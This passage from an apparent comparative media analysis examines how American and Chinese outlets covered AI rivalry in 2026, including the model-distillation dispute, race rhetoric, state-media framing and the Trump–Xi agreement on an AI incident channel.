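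Chinese readers mostly got the commerce ministry's own words. The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused Washington of monopolizing computing power and using security agencies to interfere in ordinary business. Phoenix posted the full text at 9:37 p.m. Beijing time on September 9, under a headline that said only that the US had made an accusation and the ministry had responded. Twelve minutes later Wallstreetcn, a commercial finance site, published it with "technological hegemony" in the headline. After midnight Qianlong, a Beijing news site, carried the state broadcaster's version under a headline that called the charges baseless in fact and law and a typical double standard. Xinhua rewrote the ministry's response as a news report but quoted no one else.

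Two of these four outlets are not state media, but the four articles are really one government statement with four headlines.

Global Times did more reporting in English. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) summarized the American charges, including the claim that distillation strengthens China's military and its ability to mount cyberattacks. It then quoted a Chinese academic who blamed them on American anxiety. As evidence of that anxiety, it quoted Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, who had said "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". The AP also quoted Bessent, but chose a more confident remark from a different event, where he said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distill American models.

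| | American coverage | Chinese coverage |
|---|---|---|
| **Main claim** | Chinese companies extract restricted abilities from American models on an industrial scale | Distillation is normal, and Washington is using it as an excuse to suppress competitors |
| **Main sources** | Security agencies, the White House, Anthropic and OpenAI | The commerce and foreign ministries, and Chinese academics |
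| **Charge of hypocrisy** | Rare | American companies distill Chinese models themselves |
| **Missing fact** | How much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation | Which American companies distilled which Chinese models |

Each side's weakest claim was about the evidence. Chen and Li wrote that the American agencies had provided none. But according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies listed which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. These details are not proof, and Global Times could fairly have asked for the records behind them, but its readers would not have guessed how specific the accusation was.

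The Chinese counter-accusation was much vaguer. The ministry said in September that American companies' own research reports disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, but it named no company or report, although naming them would have been easy if the reports are public. There is some truth behind the claim. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese trade publication Digitimes, pointed out that prominent American developers were building products on Chinese open models. However, building on a model that its owner gives away is not the same as getting around restrictions on a closed one.

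The ministry's position was also inconsistent. CSET, which translated the July statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), noted that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation is common among companies in both countries.

The most useful reporting came in November, when Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. Their article, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), describes a 2024 paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba researchers published a paper in 2025 on using OpenAI's models to make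 training material for Qwen.

Chinese researchers did distill American models, and said so openly. But a few thousand answers contain far less text than the billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) that the American agencies described, and academic papers can't show that anyone disguised their requests.

The sources also disagreed about how much of China's AI progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Three days later, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) sided with the official in a joint report that attributed much of China's "apparent progress" to extraction. Neither government has much reason to publish a careful estimate of how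 much distillation contributed. If the committee is right, the Chinese story of self-reliance is mostly wrong, but if the two people Reuters quoted are right, American officials are underestimating Chinese engineers.

### Same frame, reversed roles, comparable frequency

The distillation dispute is a favorable case for the mirror-image idea because both sides made accusations about copying. Both sides also made two of the five charges that Bronfenbrenner heard in 1960. First, each government portrayed the other as the aggressor. Washington called the distillation "malicious," and Beijing called the response hegemony. Second, each said the other's statements could not be trusted. American officials accused Chinese companies of hiding who they were, and the Chinese ministry said fighting distillation was a pretext for monopoly.

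Each side also portrays the way the other's companies distribute their models as a plan for domination. Chinese outlets describe closed American models as a way to keep AI for a few rich companies. A House Homeland Security Committee report describes China's free models as a deliberate strategy to make the world dependent on them, and compares them to the cheap Huawei equipment that American carriers bought and later had to remove. The committee is not a news outlet, but journalists quote such reports.

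The frames still differ slightly, because the American story is about theft and the Chinese story is mainly about hypocrisy and exclusion. The ministry boasted that China's open models were available to American companies, and did not complain that those companies had used them. China Daily's August editorial *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) went further, treating American use of Chinese models as an "implicit admission" that they had become too important to ignore. The gap is wider outside the distillation dispute, where American stories often warn about what Chinese AI could do, while Chinese stories more often warn about what Washington will withhold.

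Much of this difference follows from the two countries' positions. The United States leads, so it has technology worth copying, while China depends on American chips and could lose access to them. If Chinese labs took a clear lead and closed their models, Chinese outlets might well start writing about theft, and American outlets about monopoly. This is only a guess, but the possibility is a reason not to attribute the difference entirely to culture or propaganda.

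Each country's media portray their own side as honest and the other as cheating, but journalists in both countries generally agree that America has led and that China has been catching up. Some of the people in these stories disagree with how reporters portray them. One source told Viola Zhou, in a remark that Columbia Journalism Review repeated to her, that Americans think China wants to unseat them, but that young Chinese had really been "inspired by new technology developments such as OpenAI".

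Nobody has properly tested the condition on frequency. Xie and Jiang reported figures of 48% competition and 5% cooperation for two American newspapers, but no study has applied the same codebook to Chinese outlets. Stories about the rivalry may also be a small part of AI coverage in either country. Imbrie and colleagues suggested that most American media coverage of AI may not discuss its political implications at all, since much of it is financial reporting. A proper test would take every AI article from matched outlets over the same months, code each in its original language, and count a reprinted government statement or wire story only once.

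Such a count is hard to interpret because the press works differently in each country. In September, the first American stories relied on government agencies nearly as heavily as the Chinese ones relied on ministries. But American reporters could also find Americans who disagreed with their government. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from his company's. In July, Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft signed a public letter against broad limits on distillation.

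American outlets also publicly correct their errors, and critics can cite those corrections. China Daily's August editorial cites an on-air apology by Fox News after a guest claimed without evidence that Chinese money was funding opposition to data centers in Utah.

No Chinese outlet in these examples quoted a Chinese person saying the American accusations were true. The commercial business press still told readers much more than the ministry did. Caixin Global (2026), the English-language service of Caixin, set out the accusations company by company, including the claim that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It also explained that neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation, which is one reason American companies had lobbied rather than sued. Caixin's Chinese-language article *英伟达、Meta、微软和戴尔等联名支持开源模型 为“蒸馏”正名* (2026) ("Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft,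 Dell and Others Back Open Models and Clear Distillation's Name") covered the letter from American companies. It showed Chinese readers that Americans were divided, but it also suited Beijing, because the letter defended the practice that Washington was attacking.

Overall, American and Chinese media each blame the other country, but they fear different things. "Mirror image" fairly describes the accusations in a dispute like this one but not the coverage as a whole, at least until someone has counted comparable samples.

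### Beijing's language of cooperation

Chinese officials and state media regularly combine complaints about America with calls to work together. The foreign ministry spokesperson who rejected the American charges on September 9 also said the two countries should cooperate more. That evening, the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and offered "constructive and professional" talks in the same paragraph.

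Chinese sources have long used this language. A Chinese commentary that East View Press published in English lists official proposals beginning with a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. They include a 2024 resolution on helping countries build up their AI abilities, which the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus, and a 2025 plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization. *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026) reports that after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, People's Daily called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States.

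American coverage has no equally regular counterpart, partly because American newspapers don't have to print their government's slogans. The comparison is therefore between the Chinese government and the American press. The US government has sometimes used similar language, and it sponsored its own UN resolution on AI in 2024. But its officials do not attach an offer of cooperation to nearly every complaint about China, and American reporters would probably leave the offer out if they did.

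Some evidence suggests that China's calls for cooperation are sincere. State media made them both when China was doing well and when it was under pressure. In January 2025, after DeepSeek had shocked American markets, Global Times still urged cooperation over competition, according to Asia Business Daily's *Humble about 'DeepSeek' Success in China?*. What officials say in private is better evidence, because they have no public audience to impress. When American officials raised distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended the practice but said it was open to acting against real theft of intellectual property. AsiaOne carried that account, which came from an American official with no obvious reason to flatter Beijing.

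The evidence for a tactical reading is stronger. China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* argues that China's AI strategy abroad aims both to win a good position in debates on AI governance and to spread state-centered ideas of human rights. China Media Project also examined the front page of People's Daily for August 17, 2026, which had two matching columns, one on how AI policy benefits people in China and the other on how China's AI benefits the world. The layout imitated a traditional pair of parallel sayings, and China Media Project reads it as carefully designed propaganda. The design shows that officials had thought about how the message would look, though it doesn't make the message false.

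The appeals often double as criticism. Chen and Li ended their attack on the distillation charges with a passage headed "Trust and co-op needed", in which unnamed experts warned that mistrust could damage the testing of AI for safety. They gave the example of Anthropic, an American company that had reportedly declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute before release.

The two readings are compatible because China, as the challenger, gains from open exchange and fewer restrictions. Its officials can sincerely want cooperation and also use the word to make Washington look selfish. A concession from Beijing would be stronger evidence of sincerity, but the Chinese officials in Chengdu made no concrete commitments, and the commerce ministry's September statement did not promise to investigate any of the six companies.

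## Where the race story comes from and how each side's coverage feeds the other's

American companies and officials have warned of an AI race with China since 2017, often while asking their government for contracts, looser rules or tighter controls on Chinese rivals. In China, coverage starts with the state, which sets goals for AI and also guides the outlets that report on them. Reporters in each country then treat the other country's claims as news, which gives both sides more to complain about.

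### Selling the race in Washington

The fullest account of the American side is *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026 by Transformer, an AI policy publication. According to the article, the fear of losing began with China's 2017 AI plan. The Pentagon contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded to the plan with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that looked like journalism. It described a technological contest at least as important as the space race.

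Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company prepares data for training AI models and won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Then, on January 21, 2025, the day after he attended Trump's inauguration, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A QR code linked to a letter about China's progress and a five-point plan for winning. DeepSeek had released R1 on January 20, and within a week reporters were covering the AI contest between the two countries as news.

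Others in the industry have used the argument for a wide range of requests.

| Date | Who | Channel | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | Senate testimony | Freedom to innovate in areas such as facial recognition |
| 2024 | Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | Campaign website | Defeat of California's AI safety bill, SB 1047 |
| 2025 | OpenAI | Comments on the government's AI Action Plan | Faster data center construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules |
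| 2025 | American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds | Facebook and television advertisements | No "patchwork" of state AI laws |
| August 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman | A political fund that raised over $100 million | Candidates who support a "pro-AI agenda" |

SB 1047 would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The campaign website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI" and urged Californians to contact their assembly members. Safety tests in California have no obvious connection with China, but in the race story any burden on an American developer is a gain for China. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, so the veto doesn't show that the China argument worked.

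The race argument doesn't always persuade Congress. In May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race", and Congress then considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters said America would lose to China without the ban, but Congress rejected it.

People who agree that there is a race can favor opposite policies for winning it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Altman and Amodei have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Amodei wants tighter chip controls, while Nvidia has argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". The Biden administration cited the race when it restricted exports, and the Trump administration has cited it when promoting them.

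Appeals to competition with China get people a hearing, even though they can support either side of the argument over chip sales and so don't help settle it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes the race as a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it merges economic goals with national security and brings the companies government patronage.

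Many of the people who promote the race story probably believe it, and a claim can be true even if a company profits from it. Still, some of the claims look weak. The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch".

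Transformer documents the claims and the channels much better than it documents reporters repeating the claims. Xie and Jiang found that companies were the most common source of a frame, which suggests that such repetition is common, at least in two newspapers before 2021. Officials get coverage more easily, since reporters treat whatever a president says as news. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a New York Times report from September 2026 for Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

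Journalists have also created some of the language. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications and traces the term "AI cold war" to an October 2018 article in the American magazine Wired. The article's two writers said that talk of a new cold war arms race over AI had been "pervasive in the US media" by that summer. The press has also helped to expose the selling, since a magazine reported the "sales pitch" remark.

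Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funds the center where the article's author is a resident journalist. The foundation focuses on global catastrophic risks, so its staff might welcome an article that blames race talk for undermining cooperation on safety. But the foundation also funded work at CSET and the think tank RAND, which the article names among the organizations that shaped Biden's policy of containing Chinese AI. The author was therefore criticizing the funder's own grantees, which makes the article more credible. CSET also produced the largest counts of American AI frames and employed several of the people who later worked on the October 2022 export controls.

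### Plans, guidance and official statements in China

The 2017 plan that alarmed Washington also set the agenda in China. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that the science ministry coordinated the work, and that provinces and cities launched their own AI strategies and competed to become national centers. Chinese outlets could measure progress against the plan's official 2030 goal, and American executives could quote the plan.

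The party can shape coverage without dictating every story. *Gatekeepers of Foreign Information* (Chen, 2025), an undergraduate honors thesis at the University of California, San Diego, reviews research on how propaganda officials work. Party committees own all of China's general-interest newspapers. One scholar studied leaked directives and found that the Central Propaganda Department often preferred to guide the content, extent and tone of bad news rather than ban it, while the agency responsible for websites was more likely to suppress stories. Other researchers trace journalists' self-censorship to vague rules and unpredictable punishments.

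The study of leaked directives dates from 2014 and isn't about AI, so it can't show that officials told editors to describe chip controls as strangling. Editors who know the official position could choose that word without instructions. They could also copy a ministry's statement because doing so is quick, free and safe.

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has also tried to influence what people see online. It worried that recommendation algorithms would replace officially approved top stories with personalized ones, and its March 2022 rules required the algorithms to promote "positive energy", an official term for uplifting content. Singer and Sheehan consider that requirement too vague to enforce.

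Ministries supply the official position on each new dispute, often when a reporter asks about a foreign story at a press briefing. On November 12, 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning was asked about reports that a Chinese university had obtained Nvidia H200 chips despite the export controls. She said she was not aware of the specific situation and did not deny the purchase, then criticized Washington for stretching the idea of national security. Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026) put her criticism in the headline and did not name the university until the second paragraph.

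Beijing has long accused Washington of a "cold war mentality" over US technology restrictions. He and Heeks suggest that the phrase has probably made the idea of an AI cold war more popular. Chinese officials may therefore be spreading a comparison they object to.

The fear behind the Chinese press's blockade story was reasonable. Singer and Sheehan write that in late 2022 the export controls looked like a major, perhaps existential, threat to Chinese AI. But stockpiled chips and Nvidia chips that complied with the rules, such as the H800, kept the early effect modest.

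### "Cognitive warfare"

In December 2023, Global Times' *How US vilifies China's chip progress with cognitive warfare tricks?* (2023) made American journalism itself the story. It was the seventh article in a series on "cognitive warfare", which the newspaper described as using disinformation to change people's perceptions and even their sense of identity. Its reporters accused the American media of three tactics:

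- **Defamation:** accusing Chinese companies of stealing chip technology.
- **Belittlement:** dwelling on the damage that sanctions do and dismissing China's progress.
- **Fearmongering:** exaggerating China's progress and linking its chips to the military.

Some of the criticism was fair. Global Times pointed to a January 2022 Fox Business story in which the Dutch company ASML accused a former Chinese employee of stealing its technology. According to Global Times, the story cited no source for the other side and ended with a remark about "many Chinese nationals" in America who had been accused of spying. The Chinese company involved denied the charge the next month, and Global Times said no American outlet reported the denial in its related coverage.

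The categories are a bigger problem. Reports that Chinese chipmakers are struggling count as belittlement, and reports that they are advancing count as spreading fear, so almost any American story could count as an attack. The examples of belittlement include an Associated Press article quoting a consultant who predicted that Chinese industries would "hit a wall" in 2025 or 2026 if they couldn't get next-generation chips or the tools to make them. This was a conditional forecast from a named person, and it wouldn't be warfare even if it turned out to be wrong.

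Although Global Times treated Western reporting as hostile when the news was bad for China, it then relied on the Western press for evidence that Chinese chipmaking was doing well. It cited a Reuters report that local manufacturers had won nearly half of the equipment tenders from Chinese chip factories between January and August 2023.

In 2021 a US congressional commission on AI, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that the United States could lose its lead in chips. The Financial Times, a British newspaper, reported the warning, and Global Times later cited that report as an example of fearmongering in an American media campaign. An analyst told Global Times that politicians and the media inevitably cooperate with government sanctions. But Global Times's examples mostly show reporters quoting officials and experts, which is weak evidence that anyone was directing them.

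### Quoting newspapers that readers can't open

Chen's thesis examined how often Chinese newspapers cite foreign outlets that the government blocks. Chen analyzed 62,807 articles that 57 state-owned newspapers published between 2012 and 2023. Each article mentioned at least one of five outlets that China blocked at different times (the New York Times, The Economist, the BBC, The Guardian and the Washington Post) or two news agencies that it never blocked (Agence France-Presse and the Associated Press).

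After China blocked an outlet, the average Chinese newspaper mentioned it about one more time a month than the trend for the two news agencies predicted. Much of this difference came from a fall in mentions of the agencies, while mentions of most blocked outlets stayed level or rose slightly. The BBC was an exception, with no increase. Mentions of the Washington Post were already rising before China blocked it, which weakens the claim that blocking caused the increase.

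Chen used a language model to classify how newspapers used the citations and checked a sample by hand. In most citations, the newspapers treated the foreign outlet as an authority, and in very few did they attack it. About 26% of the articles were mainly about the United States, and of those, 57% portrayed it negatively and 5% positively. Articles about China as a country made up 13%, and 82% of those were positive.

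The thesis covers all subjects, so it doesn't show how Chinese newspapers quote foreign outlets on AI specifically. But its results fit the way Global Times used Reuters in 2023, and the BBC and The Atlantic in its 2026 report on Amodei's essay. They also suggest that most readers in China see only the part of a foreign article that an editor selected, while foreign readers can look up the original.

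### How Chinese commentary becomes foreign news

Foreign reporters make similar use of Chinese state media. In the summer of 2025, they did so when covering Nvidia's H20, another chip that met the American export limits. American lawmakers had proposed that spring to require location tracking in exported AI chips. Didi Tang (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, that China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on July 31 over concerns that the H20 could allow tracking.

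On August 10, Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to the state broadcaster, said on WeChat that the H20 was neither advanced, safe nor environmentally friendly. It concluded that "as consumers, we certainly have the option not to buy it", according to Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025). The technology site Tom's Hardware based *China state media says Nvidia H20 GPUs are unsafe and outdated* on the Reuters report. The rest of the headline said that state media had urged Chinese companies to avoid the chips. The writer only assumed that the quotation was a translation, which suggests that nobody at the site had checked the Chinese text.

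The headline turned a remark about having the option not to buy into advice not to buy. That was a reasonable interpretation so soon after the regulator's summons, but the headline presented it as what state media had said.

The Jensen Huang affair led to a longer exchange. On October 30, 2026, the day after the New York Times published the spying allegation against Alice Huang, China's foreign ministry called the report groundless. The two-sentence body of Global Times' *China dismisses NYT report alleging Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia CEO* (2026) gave the ministry's denial but none of the details that would help a reader judge the allegation.

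Less than three hours after Nvidia announced Huang's return in November, Global Times published a commentary urging China to "remain vigilant" and predicting further "witch hunts", possibly including congressional hearings. The American news agency Bloomberg built a story around the commentary, and The Straits Times published the story as *China warns Nvidia’s Jensen Huang comeback doesn’t end ‘malicious’ risks from US* (2026). The headline attributed a newspaper's warning to the country. The body was more useful because it also quoted independent analysts. One, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, thought Huang's return would do little to change Beijing's calculations unless Washington changed the restrictions.

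Senators questioned Huang on December 3, as the commentary had suggested they might. A Chinese commentator who writes under the pen name Niu Tanqin responded with a widely read essay, "The Disciplining of Jensen Huang Has Begun". By December 5, the English-language trade site ChinaTechNews had turned the essay into a story about Chinese propaganda, *How Beijing's Top Propaganda Proxy Turned Jensen Huang's Brutal Senate Grilling* (2026). The unsigned article described Niu Tanqin as an example of "semi-official commentators", a much weaker description than the headline's.

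These cases show how quickly a claim can spread from one country's press to the other's, but not how often this happens. They also suggest why a claim spreads in its harshest form. A foreign editor looking for China's reaction can find a Global Times commentary within hours, and a phrase like "witch hunts" makes a better story than a scholar's cautious comments. Liu and Widder described a loop between rhetoric and policy, and these cases show a smaller loop in which newsrooms in the two countries pick up each other's claims.

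### Is the race real?

Reporters often use the word "race" for contests with different goals, although the evidence for each is quite different. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a race for economic victory, which it compares to securing oil, from one for military victory, which is closer to the race to build nuclear weapons. Some people instead mean a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

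Chinese and American labs do compete for customers, and Chinese startups' share of the world's equity investment in AI startups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017, according to Singer and Sheehan. But this commercial rivalry has no obvious finish line. *The Great AI Game*, a July 2026 analysis from the Austrian research institute oiip, notes that open models have repeatedly come close to the best closed ones within months. It describes an intensifying contest between companies protecting their most advanced abilities and others copying them more cheaply.

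There is also good evidence of military rivalry. China's armed forces are preparing for what they call "intelligentized warfare", and the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy aims for "decisive superiority on the battlefield", according to He and Heeks. Many AI systems have both civilian and military uses, so security officials have reason to care about a rival's commercial progress. It is much harder to tell who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles. Critics recall the Cold War "bomber gap" and "missile gap", when Americans based policy on Soviet advantages that didn't exist.

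Most of the dispute is about superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters believe that the first country to build sufficiently advanced AI could neutralize every opponent's defenses and stay ahead permanently. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, calls the idea that the United States and China are racing to build such AI a fiction. His paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, describes it as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

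The public record mostly supports him on the Chinese government's aims. Transformer notes that AI+, China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI, and the government has not pooled the country's computing power for a national project. In The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. They concluded that American companies were racing one another and using the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it.

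The sources that call the race a fiction are less independent than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh cowrote the Wire China article and the research paper behind Transformer's article, and both Rendall and colleagues and Amadori and colleagues rely on his work for this claim. The agreement among these five publications therefore largely reflects the work of one researcher and his collaborators. The Chinese policy documents are better evidence because anyone can check them.

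His own position seems to have shifted in emphasis. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that race rhetoric could encourage developers to neglect safety, but also said it reflected "real shifts in strategy", including China's goals for global leadership. The two views are compatible if the 2017 plan aimed for economic leadership rather than a decisive advantage over other countries.

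Some evidence does suggest that China is racing to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it, though Chinese companies can have the same ambition as American ones without their government paying for a race. Amadori and colleagues mention a Chinese government commitment of one trillion yuan to AI and robotics, and reports that officials had warned Chinese AI leaders against traveling to the United States. But the money covers far more than AGI, and the travel warnings could reflect ordinary fears that the leaders would reveal secrets or be detained. According to Transformer, Zhipu had also raised roughly $2 billion, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI.

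A secret program would not appear in a published plan, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China says and does in public. They note that neither country yet has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Washington hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing to superintelligence either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

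The race could still become real because people act as if it were. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to compete for superintelligence if the American story takes hold. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" already under way, in which American controls lead to Chinese retaliation and then to harsher controls. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo argues that the aggressive American approach could lead to conflict and wreck progress on AI safety. Although Rhodium accepts that there is a race and Ó hÉigeartaigh treats its strongest version as fiction, both expect the danger to grow as the two governments respond to each other.

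## How the two presses reported the 2026 talks on AI risk

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, and AI came up each time. Reporters in both countries therefore had the same news to report at almost the same time, some of it about dangers that neither country could handle alone. If the race frame dominates coverage of AI, it should appear even in coverage of these talks.

The comparison below covers a small number of individual reports and is not a representative sample. It includes a few outlets from Singapore and Europe, whose headlines sometimes drew a contrast that the American and Chinese headlines did not.

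### Beijing in May

Trump's visit of May 13–15 was the first by an American president in nearly nine years. CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) ("World Weekly: A 'Turning Point' for US-China AI?"), a feature the state broadcaster released after the September meeting, reported that Trump and Xi had agreed their governments would hold talks on AI. In it, Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, an American think tank, described the May result as an agreement in principle. The two governments had already agreed in 2023 to hold such talks, and their delegations first met in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Xi and Biden affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

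Each government wrote its own account of the Beijing meeting. In the full title of *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the White House also promises results for American workers, farmers and industry. Zongyuan Zoe Liu compared the accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. She concluded that Washington was advertising deals and Beijing a doctrine.

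Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) found a wider gap between the American and Chinese accounts. The White House claimed that the two leaders had agreed that Iran cannot have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed a shared goal of ridding North Korea of nuclear weapons, but Chinese statements affirmed neither. An American fact sheet is therefore weak evidence of what China accepted, including for later claims about AI.

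Commentators disagreed about whether the AI talks had achieved anything. On May 25 a commentary from Fudan University (2026) said that the meeting had helped bring AI into a "more pragmatic framework" and that the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising despite intensifying competition. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, written for The Next Web before the September meeting, pointed out that nobody had signed anything. Stan also counted it as a failure that licensed American chips were still not moving. Chip shipments are a fair test of the trade relationship but a poor one of talks on risk, because two governments could agree on safety measures without selling each other chips.

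### Xiao Qian's argument against race language

On May 14, while Trump was in Beijing, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy posted an English-language essay by Xiao Qian, the scholar whom Global Times later quoted on Amodei's motives. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) argues that if the two governments discuss AI only as rivals, they might miss one of the few areas where they can still cooperate. The essay focuses mostly on cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. It also describes unofficial meetings where Chinese and American experts have kept discussing these and other risks, including loss of control over AI.

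Xiao's best argument is that an AI system may fail in a way that looks like an attack, and a government that distrusts its rival will be quick to assume it was one. CCTV's feature describes a real case of AI error, which it took from CNN. An American military analyst's chatbot wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material, and forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer rechecked the report.

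Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, makes three objections to race language itself:

- It hides how much AI in both countries depends on shared supply chains, researchers and open-source software.
- It rewards speed, so people share less information and put less effort into reducing risks.
- It encourages each government to see the other's precautions as hostile moves.

Xiao thinks a grand bargain is unrealistic and proposes small steps, such as exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises that simulate AI failures, agreement on terminology and a way to communicate about incidents. Trump and Xi agreed to set up an incident channel in September, though nothing suggests they got the idea from Xiao.

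Xiao's own precedent weakens the argument. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, during an arms race that both sides openly acknowledged. Rivals who constantly talk about winning can evidently still agree on ways to avoid disaster, at least after a scare like the Cuban missile crisis.

The May essay also attributes talk of a race to Washington and praises Beijing's openness, although Chinese outlets write about the race too, as in their headlines about Kimi K3 that summer. *Beyond the AI Race* is more balanced and treats the problem as one that both countries share. Liu and Widder made a similar complaint in an American publication three days before the Shenzhen meeting, writing that Washington and Silicon Valley respond to each major Chinese model by asking who is winning.

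### Washington in September

Both sides put the September agreement on AI in writing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an International Business Times article that ChinaTechNews reposted, quotes both texts. Each announces a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session by or in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents.

The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's new name for AI, while the Chinese text calls it AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), published by Axios, reported that the White House said the two sides had agreed to use Trump's term. If Xi agreed, Chinese officials ignored it. CCTV presented the new name as Trump's own idea and played his explanation that "artificial" means fake.

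A headline about a "super intelligence" dialogue can mislead readers into thinking the two governments were discussing how to control superhuman machines, when the agreement covers AI in general. Researchers who search for the term to find articles about catastrophic risk will have to allow for this broader use from September 2026 on.

American outlets gave the agreement prominent but cautious coverage. The Associated Press story, which ABC News published as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), credited both governments, reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, and quoted an analyst at a Beijing think tank on why the smaller steps mattered. It did not mention a race or explain what an AI incident might be. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), a version of the same AP report, linked the words "AI-related incidents"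 to an earlier story about unexpected behavior by OpenAI's systems, where readers could find an example.

Berkowitz turned to the contest almost immediately, noting under "Why it matters" that Trump had said the main thing in the AI race was beating China. But Berkowitz also asked what kind of incident would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other, which were the most useful questions in any of these reports.

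Chinese news reports were just as plain. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), an English-language news flash marked "urgent", was four short paragraphs long. About an hour and a half later, Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) placed AI near the end of the list, between drug enforcement and two giant pandas for the Atlanta zoo. Caixin relied on Xinhua's text, but its headline for Chinese readers mentioned only one of the eight outcomes, the incident channel: *中美达成八点成果共识 同意建立人工智能事件的沟通渠道* (2026) ("China and US Reach Eight-Point Consensus, Agree to Set Up Channel for AI Incidents"). China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) had taken a hopeful tone two days earlier.

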